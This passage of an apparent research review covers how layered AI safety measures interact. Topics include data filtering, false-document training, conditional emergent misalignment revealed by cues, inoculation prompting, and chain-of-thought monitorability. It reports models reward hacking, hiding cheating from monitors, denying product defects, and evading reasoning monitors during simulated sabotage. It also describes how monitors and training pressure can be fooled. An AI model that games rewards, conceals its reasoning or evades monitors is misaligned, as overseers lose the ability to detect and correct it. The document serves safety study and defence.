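For the average, the additive interaction is 10 − 45 − 45 + 80 = 0, so each intervention contributes 35 points whether or not the other is present. For the worse threat, it is 10 − 80 − 80 + 80 = −70 points, which is strong synergy. Each intervention seems worthless alone, but in an ablation each would appear to contribute the full 70 points. The average suits a developer who expects both threats equally often. The worse threat matters more if attackers can choose, since they will use whichever attack works.

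Both results can occur without A and B affecting each other inside the model. Only A protects against threat 1 and only B protects against threat 2, so the gain comes from covering both threats. Ten more interventions against threat 1 would still leave an 80% failure rate against threat 2. The number of safety measures in a pipeline is therefore a poor guide to how much protection it provides, and a developer choosing the next one should first check which threats still get through.

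*Deep Ignorance* includes a partial test of this. O'Brien and colleagues combined circuit breaking with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke harmful outputs and trains the model to avoid them. This tended to improve resistance to some attacks through the prompt, but overall the results were about the same as with circuit breaking alone. The most important weakness remained, as a model with filtering, circuit breaking and latent adversarial training still failed when the attack combined further training with information in the prompt.

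The threats a developer needs to cover also depend on how it releases the model. If the weights are public, anyone can train the model further, so data filtering is especially valuable. If the weights stay private, the developer can restrict further training and also filter prompts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest the weakness of data filtering might be useful in that case, because a developer could give trusted users access to a database of sensitive information and withhold it from others.

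### Adding false documents to filtered training

O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen filtering by also teaching the model false information about the filtered subject. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two versions of about 24,000 scientific papers, one with errors that a non-expert would not notice and one that replaced much of the content with basic school biology. They then mixed these documents into the final phase of training for models that already had the strong filter. Other researchers use synthetic documents to limit emergent misalignment.

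The false documents slightly slowed the learning of hazardous knowledge during further training, as measured by multiple-choice tests. Otherwise they gave no clear benefit over filtering alone. They often raised the models' scores on the hazardous-knowledge tests, so adding a second measure against the same knowledge often made the results worse.

False documents should not teach correct facts, so the higher scores may not mean the models became more dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped them guess answers from superficial clues. They also suspect that rewriting each paper separately produced errors that contradicted one another, so the model did not form a coherent set of false beliefs. Better documents might work, since Anthropic had earlier changed a model's beliefs this way. The documents tested,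 though, targeted knowledge that the filter had already removed and did nothing about information in the prompt.

### Knowledge and behaviour

Filtering may also work only for some kinds of harm. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether two smaller models complied with harmful requests. Other researchers had trained one on ordinary text and the other on text without toxic and harmful material. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to further training, and it was more vulnerable than the unfiltered model to prompts with several examples of compliance. Circuit breaking helped both models.

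O'Brien and colleagues propose that precise technical facts come from a small share of documents, so a filter can remove most of them. A tendency to be rude or to comply with any request needs no specialised knowledge, and a model can acquire it from a few examples. Some exposure to harmful text may even help a model recognise what to refuse, which agrees with what Sam and colleagues found when they kept such text out of pretraining. This explanation is still a hypothesis, because the two sets of models differed in size and training as well as in the material removed. Until someone tests it directly, combining filtering with circuit breaking is well supported for hazardous knowledge but much less so for harmful behaviour in general.

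## Mitigations that hide misbehaviour from later tests

The model with filtering and circuit breaking withstood each attack separately but failed against an attack that combined them. A pipeline can have a similar gap without any attacker. If one training stage teaches a bad habit, a later stage may remove it only in the situations that stage covers. The model then passes a safety test limited to those situations but keeps the habit elsewhere.

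Most of the evidence concerns *emergent misalignment*, broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning models to answer programming requests with insecure code and not warn the user. The models also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. *Reward hacking*, getting a high score without doing the task as intended, can have the same effect. A typical reward hack is a program that exits before its tests can run.

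### How a failure can move instead of disappearing

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) suggests that a model can fit bad training examples in two ways. It can become more likely to misbehave everywhere, or it can link misbehaviour to features of the examples, such as a code template. Both seem to happen. GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on ordinary prompts and 65% of the time on prompts that resembled coding tasks.

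Suppose a developer then trains this model on harmless conversations. This reduces the model's general tendency to misbehave, but because the conversations contain no code templates, it may barely affect the link between templates and misbehaviour. An ordinary evaluation contains no templates either, so it measures only the general tendency. Dubiński and colleagues call the remaining misbehaviour *conditional misalignment*, which appears only when a prompt contains a cue from the bad training data. With the cue, the misbehaviour is as broad as before and includes harmful advice and extreme views on unrelated subjects.

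To check whether a mitigation reduced misbehaviour or only moved it to prompts that contain the cue, a tester can ask models trained with and without the mitigation the same questions, both with and without the cue. The rates of misaligned answers below are invented.

| | Standard prompts | Prompts with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 20% | 60% |
| Mitigation with a real reduction | 2% | 6% |
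| Mitigation that displaces the failure | 2% | 60% |

The two mitigations look identical under standard prompts and differ only under cued ones. Comparing the cued rates directly is safer than looking for an interaction between mitigation and cue, because whether an interaction appears can depend on the scale. The real reduction removes 90% of failures in both columns, so it shows no interaction on the multiplicative scale but an interaction of −36 points on the additive scale.

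The tester also needs, for comparison, a model that was not trained on the bad data. If that model misbehaves under the cued prompt too, the prompt alone is enough to elicit misbehaviour.

### Safety training in chat after reward hacking

In Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, models that learned to reward hack during reinforcement learning in a realistic production setting also became misaligned in other tasks. The researchers then applied safety training based on human feedback, using prompts that resembled ordinary chat.

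According to Dubiński and colleagues, this training eliminated misalignment in chat-like evaluations, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained in agentic evaluations, where the model carries out a task rather than just answering a question. A developer who tested only chat would have concluded that the training had solved the problem.

Adding agentic tasks to the safety training, the obvious remedy, can only cover situations that developers think to include. The cues in the next experiments would be hard to anticipate.

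### Diluting bad data with harmless data

In practice, bad examples usually enter training mixed with much more harmless data. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure-code examples with helpful, harmless and honest conversations in different proportions, then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on each mixture. They asked the resulting models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each. The cue was a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) telling the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string.

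| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Misaligned, standard prompts | Misaligned, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

With standard prompts, the models looked almost completely aligned even when only 10% of the data was harmless. Raising the harmless share to 80% lowered the rate of misalignment on cued prompts by about a tenth in GPT-4o and by just over a quarter in GPT-4.1. Dilution therefore removed nearly all the misalignment that an ordinary test would detect, but left much of the misalignment that appeared only with a cue. Some of this conditional misalignment remained even when only 5% of the data was insecure code.

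The averages also hide that, on some questions, GPT-4o gave more misaligned answers at an intermediate share of insecure code than at a higher one. Dubiński and colleagues trained six models instead of three at several of these shares, and the difference was still too large to put down to chance.

A second experiment used a topic as the cue. The training data was recipes, and only the fish and seafood recipes contained a poisonous ingredient. After training on a mixture with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary versions of three questions. When the same questions mentioned a fishing trip, the maritime industry or a seafood dinner party, it gave misaligned answers 8.7%, 4.3% and 1.4% of the time, respectively. The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test on which models with ordinary emergent misalignment do worse. GPT-4.1 gave some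 misaligned answers even to the ordinary questions.

### Training on harmless data afterwards

A developer who discovers emergent misalignment might try to correct it with further training. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models first on insecure code alone, then on up to 10,000 helpful, honest and harmless conversations. After training on all 10,000, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers under standard prompts. Under a coding prompt, the rate was 0.41%, roughly ten times the rate under standard prompts.

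The paper presents this as another case of hidden misalignment, but most of the reduction looks real. The cued rate of 0.41% is about ten of 2,400 answers (800 from each of three models), compared with about one under standard prompts. The misaligned answers were concentrated in two of the eight questions. Mixing the same two kinds of data left cued rates above 20%, so correcting the model later seems to work much better than diluting the data, although the experiments did not match the amounts of data.

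At a rate this low, a tester would still need about 730 cued answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer. The pattern also appeared in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and with harmless data from another source.

### How inoculation prompting works

Inoculation prompting leaves the bad examples in the training data and adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to their prompts. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of programming solutions that pass one visible test and fail on other inputs. Normally the model would learn to write such code whenever someone asks for a program. If the training prompt asks for code that passes only that test, the bad solution follows instructions, and training puts less pressure on the model to change its usual behaviour.

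Wichers and colleagues tested inoculation prompting with supervised fine-tuning on four problems: reward hacking, a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, sycophancy about mathematics, and toxic replies. It reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four and mostly preserved the skills the data was meant to teach. In one reward-hacking experiment, every training example was a hack, yet two of the four inoculation prompts produced models that solved more problems correctly than the original model. Unrelated instructions, such as a request not to use C#, worked much worse, so a difference between training and test prompts can't by itself explain the benefit.

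Prompts that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually inoculated better against it. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases tested. The fifth gave no correlation because the untrained model ignored the instructions. Small changes in wording could also matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, but replacing "behave" with "respond" made the prompt much less effective.

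Two of the six models Wichers and colleagues tested became more likely to produce the unwanted behaviour when asked to. Qwen 2.5 7B, which had been inoculated against reward hacking, also complied with more harmful requests in general. These were early signs that the right prompt might still elicit the behaviour.

### What can undo an inoculation

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the inoculation prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Repeating that prompt in a later test would request bad behaviour, so the tests with harmless system prompts were more informative. For example, the model gave misaligned answers when told to be "maximally truth-seeking". The same harmless prompts did not produce misaligned answers from the original GPT-4.1 or a version trained on secure code, so the misalignment came from the insecure-code training. The comparison shows that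 misalignment survived inoculation, but not how much inoculation reduced it under those prompts, because it did not include a model trained on insecure code *without* inoculation.

Another experiment included that missing version. The training data contained 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as his favourite composer, among 3,000 harmless examples. The 90 questions all asked for an unusual answer format, and the trained model sometimes said its name was Hitler when it answered in that format. The inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The rates below are for questions that used the unusual format.

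| Claims to be Hitler | No system prompt | With the inoculation prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without inoculation | 31% | 0% |
| Trained with inoculation | Near 0% | Near 100% |

Inoculation lowered the rate of the behaviour by about 31 points without a system prompt but raised it by almost 100 points with the prompt used in training. The behaviour became more reliable only in a setting that an ordinary test would omit. These results exclude one of the ten models, in which inoculation failed altogether.

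Some less similar prompts also brought the behaviour back, including one with the opposite meaning, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Another trigger that Dubiński and colleagues list for inoculated models, "When roleplaying, be funny!", is not good evidence of displacement, because models trained without inoculation claimed to be Hitler 69% of the time under the same prompt. A second inoculation prompt, about well-known people of the twentieth century, left a much narrower set of triggers. Even very similar prompts brought back the Hitler claims only if they kept the meaning of the original.

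A reasonable excuse in the training prompt can also hide misalignment from standard tests. In an earlier experiment, models trained on examples where users asked for insecure code to use in teaching seemed aligned. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the evaluation with questions that mentioned preparing class materials. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to these questions 7.1% of the time, but almost never did so under standard prompts. GPT-4o stayed at 0.3%, so the result does not hold for every model.

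### Inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning

Dubiński and colleagues note that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's study, and that Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. The study evaluated models without the inoculation prompt, so this figure does not measure how they would behave if a similar prompt appeared later.

There is still reason to expect better results in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own responses. Most of the experiments above used responses from elsewhere. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this difference by training GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, written either by GPT-4.1 itself or by another model. With the exact inoculation prompt present, the misalignment rate was 11.6% after training on GPT-4.1's own answers and 21.6% after training on the other model's. Harmless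 and opposite versions of the prompt produced no misalignment when GPT-4.1 had written the answers. Training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

Anthropic's models also wrote out their reasoning during training. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate under the inoculation prompt was 18.4% after ordinary training and 3.1% after training on answers that included reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues attribute the improvement to the reasoning, which can supply a harmless explanation for a wrong answer. But the reasoning text can account for only a small part of the improvement, because the rate was 6.3% when they trained on the same final answers with the reasoning deleted.

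These results suggest the cued failure is smaller under conditions closer to Anthropic's, but they come from supervised fine-tuning. Inoculation prompting has not worked in every reinforcement learning experiment. A replication by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit in the models it tested.

### Documents that present reward hacking as acceptable

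An inoculation prompt has to be present during the training that causes the problem. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) asked whether developers could prepare a model beforehand, so that later reward hacking would not make it misaligned. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents they had generated, which described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix faults. The model then spoke more favourably of reward hacking, including in debates and under prompts designed to change its answers, and rated its own hacks more highly.

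They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that cheating was the practical way to pass. They scored misalignment from 0 to 1 by averaging ten measures, including whether the model would blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system and whether it would frame a colleague.

Models that learned to hack without any mitigation scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models first trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and were worse on all ten measures. Inoculation prompts kept misalignment close to the level of models that never learned to hack. Most of these prompts also worked on models trained on the documents, but one became unreliable, even though it contained the same claim as the documents. The documents failed as a mitigation and seem to have interfered with another.

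The documents raised scores on the blackmail test even before reinforcement learning, so part of the gap is not an effect of hacking, but the gap remained when that test was excluded. More practice at hacking doesn't explain the gap either, because models in both groups ended up hacking almost every time, and GRPO has little left to reinforce once every answer it compares is a successful hack.

A control experiment shows that such documents can influence later training. Jose and Stastny wrote other documents saying that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences. Neither these documents nor reward hacking alone changed the model's moral reasoning much, but together they made it much more likely to reason from consequences, which is a synergy between two training stages. The researchers suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one,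 such as a link from pretraining between cheating and general bad behaviour. They used only one model and one set of programming problems, so this explanation is still a hypothesis. They acknowledge that more documents, or better ones, might work.

Further training, rather than a cue, was needed to expose the hidden failure in this experiment. Interviewing the model after training on the documents would have been misleading, as it would have been for the shipping clerk that still endorsed its charter. The failure can be detected by running the next training stage and then measuring behaviour.

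### Inoculation during midtraining

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) had more success with documents by tying the documents' message to a token the model had never seen. The documents described AI systems that behaved badly when this token was present and well otherwise. The researchers midtrained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of these documents, mixed with ordinary text. They later fine-tuned it on risky medical, financial and sporting advice, with the new token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token.

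With the documents, the model's rate of misaligned answers fell from 49% to 21% on new advice questions, and from 41% to 17% on average across six broader tests. The model still learned harmless features of the fine-tuning data, such as answering in German. Inoculation prompting did better on the advice questions and about as well on the broader tests.

O'Brien and colleagues then told the model that it was in a certain "mode", using ordinary English words and leaving out the special token.

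| System prompt | Advice questions | Broader tests |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 21% | 17% |
| "Sandbox" mode | 38% | 27% |
| "Simulation" mode | 43% | 33% |
| "Quarantine" mode | 51% | 37% |

Before the fine-tuning on risky advice, all four prompts gave rates of 0% and 2%, so the words alone do not cause misbehaviour. With the "quarantine" cue, the model trained on the documents misbehaved about as often as the model without them did when uncued. With "sandbox", a good part of the reduction remained. The documents therefore reduce misbehaviour under ordinary prompts and, to a lesser extent, under some cues, though a full comparison would also need the cued rates of a model without the documents.

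The method was also difficult to tune. Misalignment was lowest with 300 million tokens of documents and higher with 1.8 billion, perhaps because so many examples of bad behaviour outweighed the statement that such behaviour belonged only with the token. The same recipe was ineffective in a 30-billion-parameter model and produced mixed results in a 550-billion-parameter model.

It looked better in a reinforcement learning experiment that rewarded only dangerous advice. Every model given the full range of documents continued to show almost no misalignment without the token, whereas inoculation prompting failed in at least one run. But when the reward also required answers to follow formatting instructions, including similar instructions in a test question brought back some of the misalignment.

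### Self-reports combined with inoculation prompting

Conditional misalignment can also shrink when developers add a second mitigation. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on unpopular artistic preferences, which had made it misaligned on unrelated subjects. They trained some versions with *self-reports* (answers in which the original model described itself) mixed in, some with an inoculation prompt, and some with both.

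Self-reports and inoculation prompting reduced misalignment on largely different measures, and the combination worked better than either alone. Tagade and colleagues then used nearly the same system prompts that had exposed conditional misalignment in inoculated models. The combination reduced misalignment under these prompts too, which is good evidence of a real reduction because inoculation had previously failed there.

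The models with self-reports adopted fewer of the unpopular preferences, though they still adopted some, so part of the gain may come from learning less. Self-reports also require more training data, 50% more at the highest setting. The cued test covered only one model, one dataset and three training runs. Interventions of this kind worked less well when the bad data was insecure code.

The same researchers found that the order of training matters. When GPT-4.1 was already misaligned, further training on correct financial advice, correct medical advice, general knowledge or recognising its own writing reduced average misalignment from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.03 for the original model. Training on the same material before the bad data protected less consistently. In Qwen2.5-32B, starting with correct financial or medical advice made the model more misaligned after training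 on risky financial advice. These comparisons used standard prompts, so they do not show how much conditional misalignment remained.

### Finding the right cues

How well a cued test detects misbehaviour depends on its cues. A developer with access to the training data can put standard safety questions in the format of each data source and repeat them under each inoculation prompt, as well as under variants of the prompt with similar and opposite meanings. The cues need not match the training data exactly. Dubiński and colleagues found that a web-programming template, a template of unfilled Python variables and a note that the user was a programmer all increased misalignment in models trained on insecure code.

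Hidden misbehaviour is harder to find when the developer does not know which training examples were bad. Dubiński and colleagues suggest testing as many kinds of situation as possible, or using automated tools that search for unintended behaviour based on patterns in the training data. They doubt that broader testing alone would reliably find an unknown trigger. Outside testers who cannot see the training data are the least likely to find it, because they would have no reason to ask a model about fishing if it passed every standard question.

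## Training that changes what reasoning monitors can see

Developers who cannot anticipate every cue can still watch a model while it works. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. A monitor, usually another language model, can read the task and the chain of thought, score how strongly the text suggests misconduct, and flag the case if the score passes a threshold.

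*Monitorability* is how well a monitor can detect misconduct from a model's written reasoning. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (Yong, Arnav and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons that incriminating steps appear in this reasoning: a hard task may force the model to write them down, or the model may tend to write them even when it doesn't need to. Later training can weaken both, because a more capable model needs fewer written steps and a change of style can alter what the model mentions.

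Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add that a monitor uses the chain of thought for a purpose it was not trained to serve. Training shapes the text to help produce outputs that earn a high reward, so a detail that would help a monitor but does not improve the output can disappear without lowering the reward.

### When the monitor's verdict enters the reward

A developer whose monitor finds misconduct may want to penalise the flagged cases during reinforcement learning. The model can then avoid the penalty by behaving better or by writing less of what the monitor recognises, and both earn the same reward. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues warned of this in 2025. According to Anwar and colleagues' summary of the finding, training directly against a monitor can leave the bad behaviour in place and make it harder to see in the chain of thought.

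Suppose a model misbehaves on 20% of tasks and a monitor catches nine in ten of those cases. Training with a penalty based on the monitor's verdict lowers misconduct to 15% of tasks, but the monitor then catches only one case in fifteen. If the developer blocks every flagged case, the misconduct that gets through rises from 2% to 14% of tasks in this hypothetical example.

| | No monitor in deployment | Monitor in deployment |
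|---|---|---|
| No penalty in training | 20% | 2% |
| Penalty in training | 15% | 14% |

The penalty helps slightly in an unmonitored system, but in a monitored one it raises unstopped misconduct from 2% to 14%. A developer who counted only flags would see them fall from 18% of tasks to 1% and might conclude that training had nearly eliminated misconduct. To detect the mistake, the developer would need a measure of misconduct that does not depend on the monitor.

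Anwar and colleagues deliberately trained a model to hide its cheating from a monitor. They rewarded Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for passing the tests it could see on short programming problems without alerting the monitor, and used hidden tests to identify cheating. The version they selected cheated on 86.3% of problems. The monitor flagged 1.4% of the cheating solutions and 2.9% of the others, so it was slightly more likely to flag a solution that did not cheat. Because they picked this version for its concealment, the result shows how bad the problem can get but not how often it occurs.

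### Keeping reasoning away from graders

One precaution is to hide the chain of thought from the automated graders that score a model's responses during reinforcement learning. OpenAI and Anthropic have both exposed it to graders by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's account of its case and notes that Anthropic's graders could see the reasoning in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

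OpenAI found its errors by building a system that automatically detects such grading and running it on past training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the trajectories (complete records of the model's attempts at a task). OpenAI's investigators argued that this probably did little damage, because seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores and the monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected training. They also repeated the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and its monitorability score did not change.

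Redwood's reviewer, who mostly agreed, wrote that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had caused. The remaining concern is about rare statements. If 0.1% of the affected trajectories mentioned a misaligned goal and the grader marked down only those, it would penalize about 1.5 trajectories in every 100,000. That is far too few to show in an average score, but a very large training run could still teach the model to stop mentioning the goal. The reviewer estimated perhaps a 3% chance of this general kind of suppression. Even then, a monitor would probably catch the model's harmful actions, and the main loss would be evidence that the model had a bad goal.

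### What output training does to reasoning

Hiding a model's reasoning from graders removes direct pressure on it, but not indirect pressure. Anwar and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hadida, Bhanji and colleagues, which found that supervising only a model's outputs can make its reasoning less informative, and that this effect can spread to tasks outside the training. Redwood's reviewer thought this spillover was plausibly a larger threat to monitorability than the small amount of accidental grading.

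The spillover probably occurs because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer. If training makes a model less likely to mention a subject in its answers, the model may also mention it less while reasoning. Refusal training and constitutional training both change what a model writes, so either could affect a monitor without the developer intending it. Researchers usually test these interventions by measuring the answers, which would not show the effect on the monitor.

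Training on outputs can also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers increased monitorability, although hard problems produced much smaller gains than easy or medium ones. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the largest scale then in use did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. Whether training raises or lowers monitorability seems to depend on the tasks and the model, so a developer cannot infer it from the general type of training.

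Two other kinds of training caused losses in experiments by Anwar and colleagues. In one, they rewarded GPT-OSS-120B for shorter reasoning, which makes a model cheaper to run. Another model rated how complete and readable the chains of thought were, from 0 to 4. After 200 training steps, the average rating on difficult science questions fell from 3.794 to 3.480. The loss is small, but it came from training that had no connection with safety or monitoring.

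They also repeated an experiment by Haskins, Chughtai and Engels in which a customer-support model was trained on documents. The first documents taught it to conceal product defects, and later ones described a monitor and said the model would be shut down if the monitor found reasoning about concealment. None of the documents contained an example of disguised reasoning. After this training, the model explicitly denied a defect in 55.6% of the cases where there was one, compared with 0.7% for the original model, and the monitor caught only 39.5% of the denials. Developers who use documents to teach a model about its own situation, as in midtraining, therefore need to check what those documents teach it about monitors.

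### Training a model to reason in character

Yong and colleagues tested whether training a model to control the style of its reasoning would also affect monitoring. They took 15,000 math problems that gpt-oss-20b had solved correctly and had GPT-5.5 rewrite each chain of thought in the voice of a different persona, keeping the final answer. They then fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on the rewritten examples, none of which used a misaligned persona or involved hiding anything from a monitor.

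To test the result, they gave the model a main task and a covert side task. GPT-5.5 served as the monitor and saw only the main task and the chain of thought. Their measure, called g-mean², is

g-mean² = TPR × TNR,

where TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of completed side tasks that the monitor flags and TNR (the true negative rate) is the share of innocent cases that it leaves alone. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, as does one that flags nothing.

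| Model | g-mean² |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.94 |
| Persona-trained model | 0.68 |
| Persona-trained model, told to hide the side task | 0.22 |

Yong and colleagues set the monitor's threshold separately for each model, aiming to flag 5% of innocent cases. If the actual rate was close to 5%, the monitor caught about 99% of the side tasks in the original model, 72% in the persona-trained model and 23% when that model had instructions to hide. An outdated threshold cannot explain the drop, because each model had its own. The persona-trained model often completed the side task without mentioning it.

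The persona-trained model also wrote shorter chains of thought, but it was less monitorable even at matched lengths. The loss was smaller when the side task was difficult. Its monitorability score was 0.16 below the original model's on physics side tasks it could solve without written reasoning, and 0.07 below on those that required it. A larger model, Kimi-K2.6, was also harder to monitor after persona training, but it became almost fully monitorable on longer agentic tasks when it was not instructed to hide. This protection may weaken over time, since Yong and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of task a model can complete without written reasoning has roughly doubled each year.

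Yong and colleagues also found that prompting the model to state any hidden objective or outside influence generally improved monitorability. In two tests whose questions contained a hint or misleading suggestion, the prompt restored monitorability to about its original level in one and above it in the other. The persona-trained model can therefore still report what it is doing, but whether it does depends partly on the prompt, much as context determined whether some inoculated models misbehaved. The researchers used only supervised fine-tuning and deliberately sought an unusually controllable model. They did not identify why training on personas gave the model such general control.

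Developers already use persona training to shape how an assistant behaves. This study gives them a reason to exclude the chain of thought from that training, or at least to retest the monitor if they include it.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI later reported a similar decline when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, finding the model harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for three monitors that all saw the task but differed in what else they could read.

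| What the monitor reads | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Less monitorable at most lengths |
| Actions and outputs only | More monitorable |
| Everything | Less monitorable at most lengths |

Most of the loss came from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared long chains of similar length, but it remained in two test environments where a planted cue influenced Astra's answers and the chain of thought gave a reason that appeared independent of the cue. The improvement for the action-only monitor is also less reassuring than it looks. In one environment, Astra scored better only because it hid leaked data less skilfully.

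Astra was much better at following instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. OpenAI found that in reasoning chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning. By contrast, *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, published by The Decoder in March 2026, described an earlier study in which reinforcement learning on checkable problems reduced this kind of control by more than a factor of ten.

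The cause of the increase in control is uncertain. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that it did no significant direct grading of the reasoning, and it doubts that the model's architecture is the explanation. It found that the increase accompanied a growing ability to complete tasks without written reasoning. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) quotes safety researchers who worried about Astra's looped design, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly. They mainly feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further. Inc. Russia later described an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to Astra that attributed the loss of transparency partly to architecture, training methods and efforts to save computation, as well as to greater capability. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's earlier statement, which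 was about control over the reasoning, not monitorability as a whole.

OpenAI also instructed Astra to covertly sabotage the company's systems in a simulated environment. Astra evaded monitors that read only the chain of thought much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. A sensitive monitor designed for the test could read everything and caught nearly all the successful sabotage, but the monitoring system OpenAI uses in production sometimes failed to give such cases its highest priority. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could disguise the reasoning that a difficult task requires.

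OpenAI released Astra mainly because other tests suggested that it was better aligned. In one of these tests, the company replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. As in the invented example, these counts depend on both the amount of misconduct and the share that the monitor detects. If detection alone explained the difference, the monitor's detection rate for serious misconduct would have to be less than half as high for Astra as for Sol. Such a large gap seems unlikely for actions as visible as deleting data, so some of the improvement is probably real, but the flag counts probably overstate it. When a model has become harder to monitor, tests that check outcomes without using a monitor are better evidence of its alignment.

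### Restoring monitorability with more training

Anwar and colleagues tried to repair damaged monitorability by adding a training stage that rewards chains of thought for carrying information about the output. Earlier work had rewarded the model for making a monitor more accurate, but the gains were limited and inconsistent, and a model trained this way can adapt to that particular monitor. Anwar and colleagues instead maximised the *conditional mutual information* I(O; Z | X), where X is the prompt, Z is the chain of thought and O is the output. This measures how much reading the chain reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the prompt.

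To estimate it, they sample n pairs of chains and outputs for each prompt x. The reward for pair i is

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))],

where π is the probability that the model gives to output oᵢ after the prompt and a chain, and |oᵢ| is the output's length in tokens. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.1 after each of three others. The average is 0.275, and the reward is log(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If the probability is 0.8 after all four chains, the reward is zero, because nobody could use the chains to predict which answer would follow.

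The method concentrates on the least informative chains, so the model cannot earn most of the reward from chains that are already clear. A second term penalises the model if a given chain starts leading to different outputs than before. Without it, the model could raise its reward by inventing a private code, in which harmless-looking text reliably leads to an output no monitor would expect.

The table shows the results for the two models that had learned to conceal misconduct.

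| Source of the damage | Misconduct, before and after repair | Share of it the monitor caught, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Training against a monitor | 86.3%, then 26.6% | 1.4%, then 37.4% |
| Documents about a monitor | 55.6%, then 24.5% | 39.5%, then 93.1% |

The rate of unnoticed misconduct, which is the product of the two measures, fell from about 85% to 17% in the first model and from about 34% to 2% in the second. In the programming model, much of the drop came from better behaviour. The share of correct solutions rose from 11.2% to 48.6%, and a follow-up test showed that the model was mostly writing chains of thought that had already led to correct code before the repair. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating.

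For the model that had learned to write less, the repair recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability on one set of science questions while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in length. On two other sets it recovered 42.4% and 23.6%. Anwar and colleagues say the repair recovered "most or all" of what the models had lost, which seems to overstate the results for this model and for the programming model.

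The method also helped with undamaged models. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, one monitor's balanced accuracy in predicting whether a response would be safe rose from 60.5% to 70.2%, and a second monitor's rose from 63.8% to 74.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a monitor's accuracy on safe and unsafe cases. Gains on two other benchmarks were about 3 to 5 points.

Anwar and colleagues have not tested whether the repair survives further training or renewed pressure to evade a monitor. The next training stage can erode refusals and might also erode monitorability, so for now it would be safest to apply the repair last and measure the result.

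### Measuring the monitor and model together

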